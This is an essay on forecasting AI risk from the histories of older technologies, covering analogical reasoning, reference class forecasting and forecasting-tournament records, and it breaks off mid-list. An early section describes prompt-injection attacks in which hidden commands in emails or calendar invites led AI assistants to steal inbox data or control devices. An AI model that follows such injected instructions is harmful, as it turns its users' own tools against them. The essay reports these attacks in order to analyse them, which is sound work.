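# Forecasting AI risk from the history of older technologies: when it works and when it misleads

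## What it means to forecast AI from an older technology's history

People who try to predict the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often look to the history of an older technology. Computers acquired viruses, the atomic bomb led to an arms race, airliners became safe after decades of crashes, and the internet survived a stock market collapse. The boldest use of such a history is a replay forecast, a prediction that a new technology will go through the same sequence of events as an older one, usually faster. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the main disputes about whether AI will transform society are more about the history and future of technological change than about AI itself.

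Hooked on Mnemonics' blog post *Agentic AI Security* (March 2026) is a nearly pure example of this kind of forecasting. It starts from an OpenAI job advertisement for an analyst who would assess how cyber threats may evolve over the next 6 to 24 months. The blogger writes that we need only look to the past to do this, because the security of AI agents is "replaying the same history as traditional computing security", but faster. In the blogger's view, agents have now reached "DOS Mode", named after the operating system of most 1980s personal computers.

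A language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, and it answers a question by predicting the reply one small piece at a time. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any web page or email the user wants summarised all reach it as a single sequence. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it plan, remember and use tools, so it can send an email or run a program as well as write one. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, see the new danger in this ability to act, since a failure that used to end in unsafe text can now do real harm.

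The best-known weakness is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it should have treated only as material. Another blog post, Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, describes researchers who hid commands in shared documents, emails and calendar invitations to make assistants running on Google's Gemini model steal from an inbox or turn on the furnace. Hooked on Mnemonics compares this with Real Mode, the state in which Intel's early PC processors ran DOS. Code and data shared one memory, and any instruction could overwrite anything. Neither Real Mode nor the model has a boundary between control and data. Today's input filters and guardrails also resemble the pattern matching and checksums used as defences in the DOS era.

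### The four parts

Taken apart, the post contains these pieces, and any replay forecast needs some version of them:

- A source history, which is the older technology's record. Here it is computer security since the 1960s and 1970s, both the threats and the measures that engineers developed against them.
- A stage match, which puts the new technology at some point in the old sequence. Agents are at DOS.
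- A claim that the same causes are at work. Language models lack the boundary that Real Mode lacked.
- A speed-up factor, the number by which the forecaster divides the old intervals to date the new events. The post has no number, only the word "compressed".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with known resemblances between a source and a target, and concludes that the target shares some further feature of the source or has one like it. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, the entry separates "horizontal" relations, which are the resemblances between the two cases, from "vertical" relations, which are the connections within each case and which Hesse thought should be causal. A stage match is horizontal and a same-causes claim is vertical. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as the same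 system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. So the post's comparison can hold even though an English sentence hidden in an email looks nothing like machine code.

### How each part can fail alone

An AI forecast based on an older technology can fail because it gets that technology's history wrong. From 1999 to 2004, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) knocked out large parts of the internet every few months. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Healey, who led an investment bank's response to several of these worms, attributes their decline partly to pressure from companies and policymakers. That pressure led Microsoft to halt feature work on Windows while 8,500 employees spent two months on security. A forecaster who knows that the worms faded but not why may predict that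 AI's problems will fade too, even if nobody is working to fix them.

Forecasters who use the same history disagree most openly about which stage of it AI has reached. Hooked on Mnemonics places AI agents at the DOS stage, while Second Thoughts places them at Windows 95. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, said, "It's the '90s all over again", according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). Healey expects the years of computer worms to come next, though for a different reason: AI is finding flaws in ordinary software faster than defenders can patch them.

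The design flaw that AI agents share with early personal computers does not tell us which year of PC history agents have reached, because the flaw lasted from the early 1980s until well after 1995. Even Windows 95 had to stay compatible with DOS, so any program could still do anything to any data. The level of interest from attackers might tell us more. Second Thoughts reported no known real-world attacks of this kind on agents, beyond some clumsy hidden text in research papers, and called this unsurprising, since viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after personal computers went on sale. But in February 2026 Wilson (2026), in *History Repeats*, listed 341 malicious add-ons that were spreading data-stealing software among users of OpenClaw, an agent that many people run on their own machines. Agents may therefore still be at the DOS stage in their design, but the attention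 they attract from attackers suggests a later one.

Two things can have real similarities without sharing the cause that a forecast depends on. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable that they might be inhabited. Those similarities were real but did very little to make life probable. The March 2026 post has a stronger argument than Reid's, because the missing boundary does explain the attacks in both cases. Rebecca Lynch, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, gave much the same explanation at Black Hat.

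Still, a cause can carry over for one event in the sequence and not for the next. The blogger concedes that a worm spreading among agents would need more agents, with denser connections, than existed in March 2026. The forecast also covers the old remedies, but Second Thoughts argues that the parallel fails there, so the threats could recur without the remedies. In 1995, engineers already knew how to build a secure operating system, whereas nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI agents, even in principle.

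Requiring a known cause every time would be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He was right, though he had no causal account linking these properties. But he could test his guess, and he proposed an experiment to do so. Someone forecasting the next decade of AI can't run such an experiment, so they have to rely more on causes.

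The forecast also depends on speed, but "compressed timeline" and Wilson's "Same mistakes, MUCH faster timeline" are both too vague to give a date. If the 10 to 15 years that viruses needed is halved, the trouble arrives five to seven and a half years after the first agents, compared with 12 to 18 months if it is divided by ten. Only the second range falls within the 6 to 24 months in OpenAI's advertisement, which the post was meant to assess. There may also be no single factor that applies to every part of the process. Healey reports that the gap between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first confirmed exploitation has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch.

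A forecaster who is 80% sure of each of the four parts, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 41% sure of the dated prediction, which depends on all four.

### Base rates, trends and lessons

Several other ways of using the past get mixed up with replay forecasts, and the objections to them are different.

To find a base rate, a forecaster assembles a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to count together, and calculates what share of them had a given outcome. Deciding which cases belong is hard. The share doesn't depend on the order of events within each case. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, did something close to this to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. She searched 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more progress than the old trend would have added in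 another century. One was the first nuclear weapons, which raised the power of explosives, pound for pound, from about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times.

Ten divided by 37 is not the share of trends with large jumps, because two of the ten events, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, belong to the same trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers picked trends they thought might contain large jumps, so their count gives at most a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. Still, the investigation treats the bomb as one entry in a list, while a replay forecast would follow its history through the arms race and the treaties.

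Risk modellers use base rates more modestly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with how often a harm has occurred without language models, then estimates what those models add.

Trend extrapolation doesn't need an older technology, because it continues a quantity's own past rate of change. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks models' "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original trend as a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. A forecaster's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts that this rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that the forecaster guessed 24 to allow for some recent acceleration. Anthropic's Claude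 Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours early in 2026, when the old trend would have put it closer to seven.

This kind of forecast typically fails because the rate of change speeds up or slows down. Fisher and Severini recall that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to settle around 72%. In the United States it is now near 92%. Progress can also become harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say is happening with capabilities relevant to AI R&D in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

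People also draw lessons from history without predicting that it will repeat. SQL Slammer, a worm that crippled much of the internet in January 2003, has been used both as a forecast and as a lesson. Healey treats it as an example of what to expect in the near future. IANS Research's *Learning from the Past* (2025) treats it as a warning against releasing new technology without proper safeguards, and its advice to deploy agents carefully would still hold if nothing like Slammer ever happened again.

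The nuclear literature contains many lessons of this kind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy, and its central finding is that several of the ways they use that history do not rely on close similarity. One example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the lesson for AI is that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A disanalogy, meaning a difference between the two cases, can even be the source of the lesson, as when a successful nuclear measure turns out to be unworkable for software. The same difference could make a replay forecast wrong. Lessons still depend on causal assumptions, however. The lesson from the Baruch Plan holds only if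 states still distrust such offers for the reasons they did then.

### Alarm and reassurance

Both sides of the argument about AI use comparisons with older technologies. Comparisons with computer security and nuclear weapons mostly support alarm. Healey cites an estimate that the computer worms of 1999 to 2004 cost over $250 billion in 2025 dollars, and expects "years of hell" before defences catch up. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to take seriously the warning from AI developers that the technology threatens humanity on a par with nuclear war.

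Writers usually cite aviation to reassure. Hatz finds that those who look to the regulation of aircraft and other hazardous industries are "quite optimistic", because they think AI regulators can build on proven methods such as reporting and investigating accidents. The internet is also cited for reassurance in discussions of an AI investment bubble. Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) points out that the biggest past bubbles formed around radio, railways and the internet, all of which are still in use. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, by Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, found bubbles in the share prices of the firms behind 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. A bubble around AI would therefore be unsurprising, but this finding is not evidence that AI would outlast one, and a list of famous technologies is bound to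 include few that vanished.

People don't always draw the usual lesson from a technology's history. Hatz's optimists want to copy nuclear power regulation, among other models, while Wilson uses the early internet, which trusted every machine by default, as a warning about AI agents.

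## How accurate forecasts from past cases have been

Researchers have tested forecasts from past cases since the 1970s, mostly on questions much smaller than the future of a technology. Much of the work goes back to an episode that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*. He had put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked the members to write down privately how long they would take to finish a draft. Their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months.

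He then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had needed from the same point. Fox answered that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

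Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two approaches. The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written, and the outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases. Fox already knew that record, but his first guess was as optimistic as everyone else's because he hadn't thought to use it.

The episode is weak evidence. Kahneman himself writes that the accuracy of the outside view here was "surely a fluke", and one team's outcome can't confirm a 40% failure rate. Green and Armstrong (2004) describe a better test in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. People who relied on unaided judgment were too optimistic, while those who first thought of similar past tasks were less so and were twice as likely to finish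 within their own estimate.

### Large building projects

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a routine for large projects, which he explains in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). Called reference class forecasting, it doesn't require forecasters to guess what in particular will go wrong. They find a class of completed projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, work out the distribution of outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

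The class for British roads contained 172 completed projects, four in five of which overran their cost estimates by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32%, so a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. For a 50% chance, the planner adds 15%. The corresponding figures for rail are 57% and 40%. Reviewers first used these figures in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated its cost at about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The reviewers estimated that the project would need £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

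The UK Treasury made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares projects from before and after the change. The average overrun was 38% across 50 large public projects from the two decades before the rule, and 5% across 39 large transport projects approved under it.

That fall in overruns is less impressive than it looks, because the method raises the estimate, and any sufficiently padded budget will reduce overruns. A fairer test is whether the budgets were enough as often as their planners intended. The British budgets were meant to be enough half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them, so they were slightly too generous. Park also collected 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method. Those budgets were meant to be enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within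 them, a larger miss in the other direction.

Individual projects were still hard to predict, with the British results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. The two British groups also differ. The earlier one covered public procurement in general, and Park's data leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found a mostly favourable record with some clear failures. It did not improve the estimates in one large Danish public project, and Iceland's road authority had little to gain from it because its forecasts were already fairly accurate. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that it beat two standard techniques, simulating the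 project many times and extrapolating from progress so far. But Cantarelli and colleagues point out that it did better only when the past projects were similar enough to the one being forecast.

The method suits building projects for three reasons that don't apply to most questions about AI. First, many projects have been finished. Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) draws on 2,062 of them in 104 countries. Second, the error in each forecast can be measured the same way, by dividing actual cost by estimated cost. Third, planners usually underestimate costs, so adding a fixed percentage can correct their estimates. Flyvbjerg reports that, on average, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more, with no improvement in 70 years.

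Researchers still argue about why the errors tend to go in that direction. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and the deliberate understatement of costs to win funding, while critics such as Peter Love put more weight on complexity and honest error. The correction works under either explanation as long as the pattern continues.

Reference class forecasting stops working when there are too few comparable cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, suggests using at least 20 to 30 similar projects. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method does not apply to nuclear plants whose designs differ radically. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar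 technologies. Forecasts that AI will repeat the history of an older technology usually rely on a single case, and people want to forecast AI largely because it is unfamiliar. The method's success with British roads therefore supports collecting past cases, but it gives little reason to trust any particular comparison between AI and the personal computer.

### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong's own experiment comes closer to what people do when they reason from one history to another. They wanted to know whether experts predict the outcome of a conflict better if they compare it with earlier conflicts in an orderly way. Their procedure, which they call structured analogies, has five steps:

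1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, if possible with a list of outcomes it might have.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which of the possible outcomes it points to.
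5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In the experiment, this was to take the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

The eight conflicts were real, but the researchers disguised those that had already happened and discarded answers from anyone who recognised one. Each description was at most two pages long and came with three to six possible outcomes. The researchers recruited experts mainly through email lists, and these experts made 106 forecasts by unaided judgment and 97 by structured analogies. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

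| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's proposal to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
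| Two countries' dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did barely better than chance. Experts using structured analogies were more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts, but unaided experts were clearly more accurate in the nurses' dispute, and both groups did worse than chance in the telecoms case. Most of the overall gain from structured analogies comes from the water dispute and the players' pay demand. Without those two, average accuracy would be about 31% for unaided experts and 36% for those using structured analogies.

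People tend to quote this experiment's figure of 60% correct. It applies to experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, either themselves or through someone close to them. It is based on 23 forecasts across the eight conflicts, so a few different answers would have changed it considerably. The other structured forecasts were 39% correct. General experience did not help, as experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

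Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the two methods at random, and they counted as "unaided" 44 forecasts from people who had tried and failed to think of analogies. The experts in the structured group may therefore have known more. In 22 cases, however, an expert made a personal prediction that contradicted the expert's own analogies. Only 25% of those predictions were correct, while applying the fixed rule to the same experts' analogies would have got 45% right. The sample is small, but differences in knowledge can't explain this gap because the predictions and the analogies came from the same experts.

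The evidence on how many analogies a forecaster should use is mixed. Experts who supplied two or more were 56% accurate, against 38% for those who supplied only one. But when Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies in four ways, including weighting them by similarity, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. Perhaps a longer list helps because it is more likely to include a close match, and averaging dilutes that match with less similar cases.

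Business studies have found more support for pooling past cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a whole reference class of analogies worked better for private-equity investors than a few familiar ones. In their study of film revenues, forecasts that weighted similar films more heavily were also more accurate than regression models. But films and investments have many predecessors, while Green and Armstrong's experts often had only one or two cases to offer.

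### How people pick an analogy when nobody makes them list several

Green and Armstrong suspect that people usually find one analogy that supports the forecast they already favour, and then stop looking. In one of their examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, based on the record of Milford Haven, a Welsh port that its officials considered the most comparable site. Stewart and Leschine objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The officials may well have been right that the sites were similar, but they mistakenly treated a short period without a disaster as enough to show that the port was safe.

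Irrelevant resemblances can also sway people. In Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In a further study, 42 political science students recommended what to do in an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past crises influenced their advice. These were small groups judging made-up cases, and the studies measured whether opinions changed, not whether they became less accurate. Still, the coaches were judging players in their own sport, so expertise doesn't always prevent this effect. A label like "DOS Mode" could make a forecast about AI agents more convincing in the same way, however strong or weak the argument is.

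According to Green and Armstrong, Yuen Foong Khong concluded in his 1992 book *Analogies at War* that most of the decisions made early in the Vietnam War rested on forecasts drawn from analogies. The book's subtitle names Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu. Munich and Korea were arguments for resisting an aggressor, while Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, was an argument for staying out, so the advice depended heavily on which case an adviser picked. Historical evidence of this kind can't show what the same officials would have decided without analogies, and politicians also use analogies to justify choices they have already made.

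### The record on AI

The largest set of scored forecasts here that includes AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

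Four of the questions concerned AI performance. For three of them, the institute looked up the probabilities participants had given to the scores language models later reached. On MATH, a set of competition problems, superforecasters had given 9.3% and domain experts 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 20.1% and 43.5% on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, and superforecasters had given that outcome 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

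One event with a 10% chance happening is weak evidence against a forecast, but four out of four happening is a bad sign. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur. But faster progress in AI makes each of them more likely, so it is fairer to count this as one large misjudgment of pace than as four separate errors.

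Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

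No single correction, such as the upward shift Flyvbjerg applied to road budgets, could have fixed all the tournament's technology forecasts, because the errors ran in opposite directions for different technologies. On the climate questions, the same forecasters expected too much progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

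Across all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to extending trends, though AI models had already exceeded METR's older trend by early 2026. The result doesn't directly test forecasting by analogy, because the institute scored people and algorithms, not the kinds of reasoning people used.

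The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so the scores don't help settle whose view of the more distant risks to trust. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

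### What these studies did not test

There is even less evidence on analogies in technology forecasting. Green and Armstrong looked for earlier tests by searching databases up to August 2004 and emailing more than 800 members of two mailing lists on forecasting and decision-making. Besides the study of computer assignments, they describe one marketing test, in which a computerised method of reasoning from past cases was no more accurate than an expert buyer at predicting sales during promotions of two products. The later film-revenue study tests forecasts for new products, but a new film enters an old and well-documented market, so forecasting its revenue is more like forecasting for a new road than for an AI agent.

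None of the studies described here scored a replay forecast. Green and Armstrong's experts chose between possible outcomes that deliberately omitted timing. Reference class forecasting does predict how long a project will take or what it will cost, but not the order of events along the way. Nobody in these experiments had to match a new technology to a stage of an older one's history, or choose a speed-up factor and then check the resulting dates. Figures such as 46% or 60% therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy of a claim that AI agents will have their worm years in 2028.

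Researchers could run such a test on a technology whose early years are over, such as the smartphone. They would disguise the technology, give forecasters the history of viruses on personal computers, and ask them to date what came next. But it would be hard to keep forecasters who own smartphones from recognizing the technology. Park also warns that forecasts made after the fact in construction are of limited use because they cover only projects that were approved, funded and finished. A test on famous technologies would have the same flaw, because it would leave out those that never got far enough to have a history.

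## Choosing which history to compare AI with

Past cases are harder to choose for AI than for a new road, whose cost a planner can estimate from earlier roads. AI resembles electricity in some ways and nuclear weapons in others, so it has no obvious category, and the one a forecaster picks can determine most of the forecast.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it also arises outside AI. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man is to reach 80. He smokes, and he also runs marathons. The insurer can look up the survival rate of 50-year-old men, of smokers or of marathon runners, and will get three different answers, each correct for its own group. The insurer could combine these details and count only 50-year-old male smokers who run marathons, but each added detail leaves fewer people to count, and a complete description fits only this man. The rules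 of probability limit how the rates for different groups can relate to each other, but they don't determine which rate the insurer should use.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main theories of probability share this problem, including versions of the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. People often treat it as a weakness of frequentism in particular, the theory that a probability is a share of cases. Some versions of the rival theories avoid it, but Hájek thinks they are too uninformative to guide anyone's reasoning. His solution is to make every probability conditional. The man has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and the two don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question open, since the insurer still has to charge a single premium.

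An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions against what happens to many overlapping groups of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem in this way for anyone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of advanced AI is an individual case, so by this argument the tools can't settle which history to compare it with.

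### Four classes for AI

AI belongs to at least four classes that people use in arguments about its risks.

| AI as | Past cases | What usually followed |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology | Steam power, electricity, computers | It spread through the economy over decades, with accidents and lost jobs but no general collapse |
| A feared technology | Novels, radio, television | The alarm grew, then moved on to a newer invention |
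| A weapon | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Rivals raced to acquire it, and treaties came late and covered only part of the danger |
| A more capable competitor | Humans arriving among other large animals | The newcomer took much of the land, and many of the other species died out |

Every row describes AI accurately in some respect, and a forecaster could defend any of them, but the resulting numbers can be far apart. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for AI that is more capable than humans and estimates how often each class led to extinction. When a far more intelligent species appeared, an average of 6.7% of the existing species died out as a result. For threats that people have plausibly said could end humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, the average chance of human extinction was about 0.005%. The first figure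 is more than 1,200 times the second.

After settling on a class, a forecaster still has to make choices that can change the estimate. Freitas-Groff's estimates for the species class range from zero to 67%, depending on which species he counts and how he allows for humans being exceptional. The 6.7% is an ordinary weighted average. Using a geometric mean instead, which gives small estimates more influence, lowers it to 0.5%.

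The estimate also depends on what he counts. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so for threatening inventions he starts from a standard assumption about an unknown rate and lowers the estimate with each case that hasn't caused extinction. The estimated chance of extinction is 0.61% if he counts single inventions and 6.33% if he counts whole categories of them. The history is the same, but there are fewer categories than inventions, so there are fewer cases to lower the estimate.

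### Reference class tennis

One person may compare AI to electricity, while another compares it to the arrival of humans among the mammoths. Neither has a rule for choosing between these comparisons, so each responds to the other's with a new one. Critics call this "reference class tennis" and complain that it leads people back to arguing about the details of AI, which the historical comparisons were supposed to replace.

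Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but "not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others even when there are many. The spread of results suggests a reasonable range and shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his own exercise, people should worry more about AI the more weight they give to what humans did to other animals. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people invoke the outside view to end conversations, and Freitas-Groff replies that they should use reference classes to start them.

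Forecasters can rule out many poor comparisons by checking whether a new case, such as AI, differs from the members of a reference class more than they differ from one another. If it does, the class provides an analogy, not a base rate. Flyvbjerg's British roads pass easily, since a new road is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. A class containing steam engines, electricity and AI probably fails, because neither steam engines nor electricity could plan or write software.

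In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) thinks that the term "outside view" has made matters worse. Two years earlier he had urged people to use the outside view far more, but he changed his mind after hearing the term used in hundreds of conversations. In one of them, somebody argued that because no one had ever seen an AI "takeoff" (a rapid rise to superhuman ability), any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

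Kokotajlo found people using the term for all of these, although only the first is its original meaning:

- reference class forecasting itself
- extending a trend
- combining several methods, with intuition setting the weights
- shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts or a market
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
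- calling something unlikely "on priors", even when the prior is a hunch
- a particular model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which other people called an inside view

Kokotajlo thinks every method on the list is sometimes good. He objects that the evidence behind them varies widely, and that the good reputation of reference classes leads people to trust the rest. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird, and listeners can't tell which. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, so he recommends permanently dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead.

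A later reviewer on the forum where the post appeared agreed with much of this but not with banning the term. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving up those words. Tabooing a word was meant to be a temporary exercise in working out what one means by it. The reviewer recalled that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had usually made conversations worse. Another commenter kept using both "inside view" and "outside view" because they mark a real difference between looking for mechanisms and looking for patterns. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal, asking people what they mean, "very sensible", but he stood by his own and said other people had told him that the slogan helped. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and he suggested a poll to settle the question.

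Forecasters would still have to choose which past cases to rely on even if the term were banned. Someone who extends a five-year trend has chosen to group next year with those five years rather than with the years when earlier trends broke. Someone who reasons from how language models work is relying on past experience of which such explanations held up. Hájek's argument supports this, since the problem also arises for theories of probability that never mention counting cases.

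### Could forecasters do without analogies?

Some critics want to stop using analogies as arguments about AI risk altogether. They accept that a comparison can explain an unfamiliar idea or convey how somebody pictures it, but think it misleads when listeners take it for a model of how AI works.

Some people compare training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still maul its keeper as an adult. The comparison shows that good behaviour in training might not last. But people also raise golden retrievers, which usually turn out well. Unless someone can say what makes an AI more like the chimpanzee, the choice between the two animals depends on which conclusion the speaker wanted. Critics of such comparisons would accept them as evidence if people searched for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that support their view, and counted the outcomes. Otherwise,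 these critics prefer arguments about AI itself.

The main reply is that people can't think about anything new without comparing it to something. Even calling AI software brings in a listener's experience of other software, some of which is misleading, since engineers write ordinary programs line by line but train language models. Extending current trends, as the critics propose instead, also requires judging that the future will resemble a chosen piece of the past. In a review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran explains that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, so people typically use them where they don't yet understand enough for anything better. This is why analogies are so common in fields like this one.

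Both sides have a point, and they differ little in practice. The chimpanzee comparison is a reasonable way to raise the question of whether good behaviour lasts, but not to answer it. A speaker who also had to present the golden retriever comparison, and argue for one over the other, would soon be talking about how training works.

### The argument from past panics

When people use history to dismiss AI risk, they most often point to past fears about new technology. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might become "the monster in control". Grady and Castro (2023) based policy advice on the same argument in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, urging policymakers to hold off on new rules aimed at generative AI until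 the "hysteria" had passed.

In its crude form the argument is that people were wrong to fear some earlier thing, so they are wrong to fear AI. That proves nothing, because everybody already knew that some fears are mistaken. A better version concerns where alarm comes from, and the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, supplies most of what it needs. She describes a cycle with four stages:

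1. A new technology spreads, and people start to blame it for changes in society that already worry them.
2. Politicians take up the worry, sometimes for their own advantage, and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unrelated to the previous one.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has everyone's attention.

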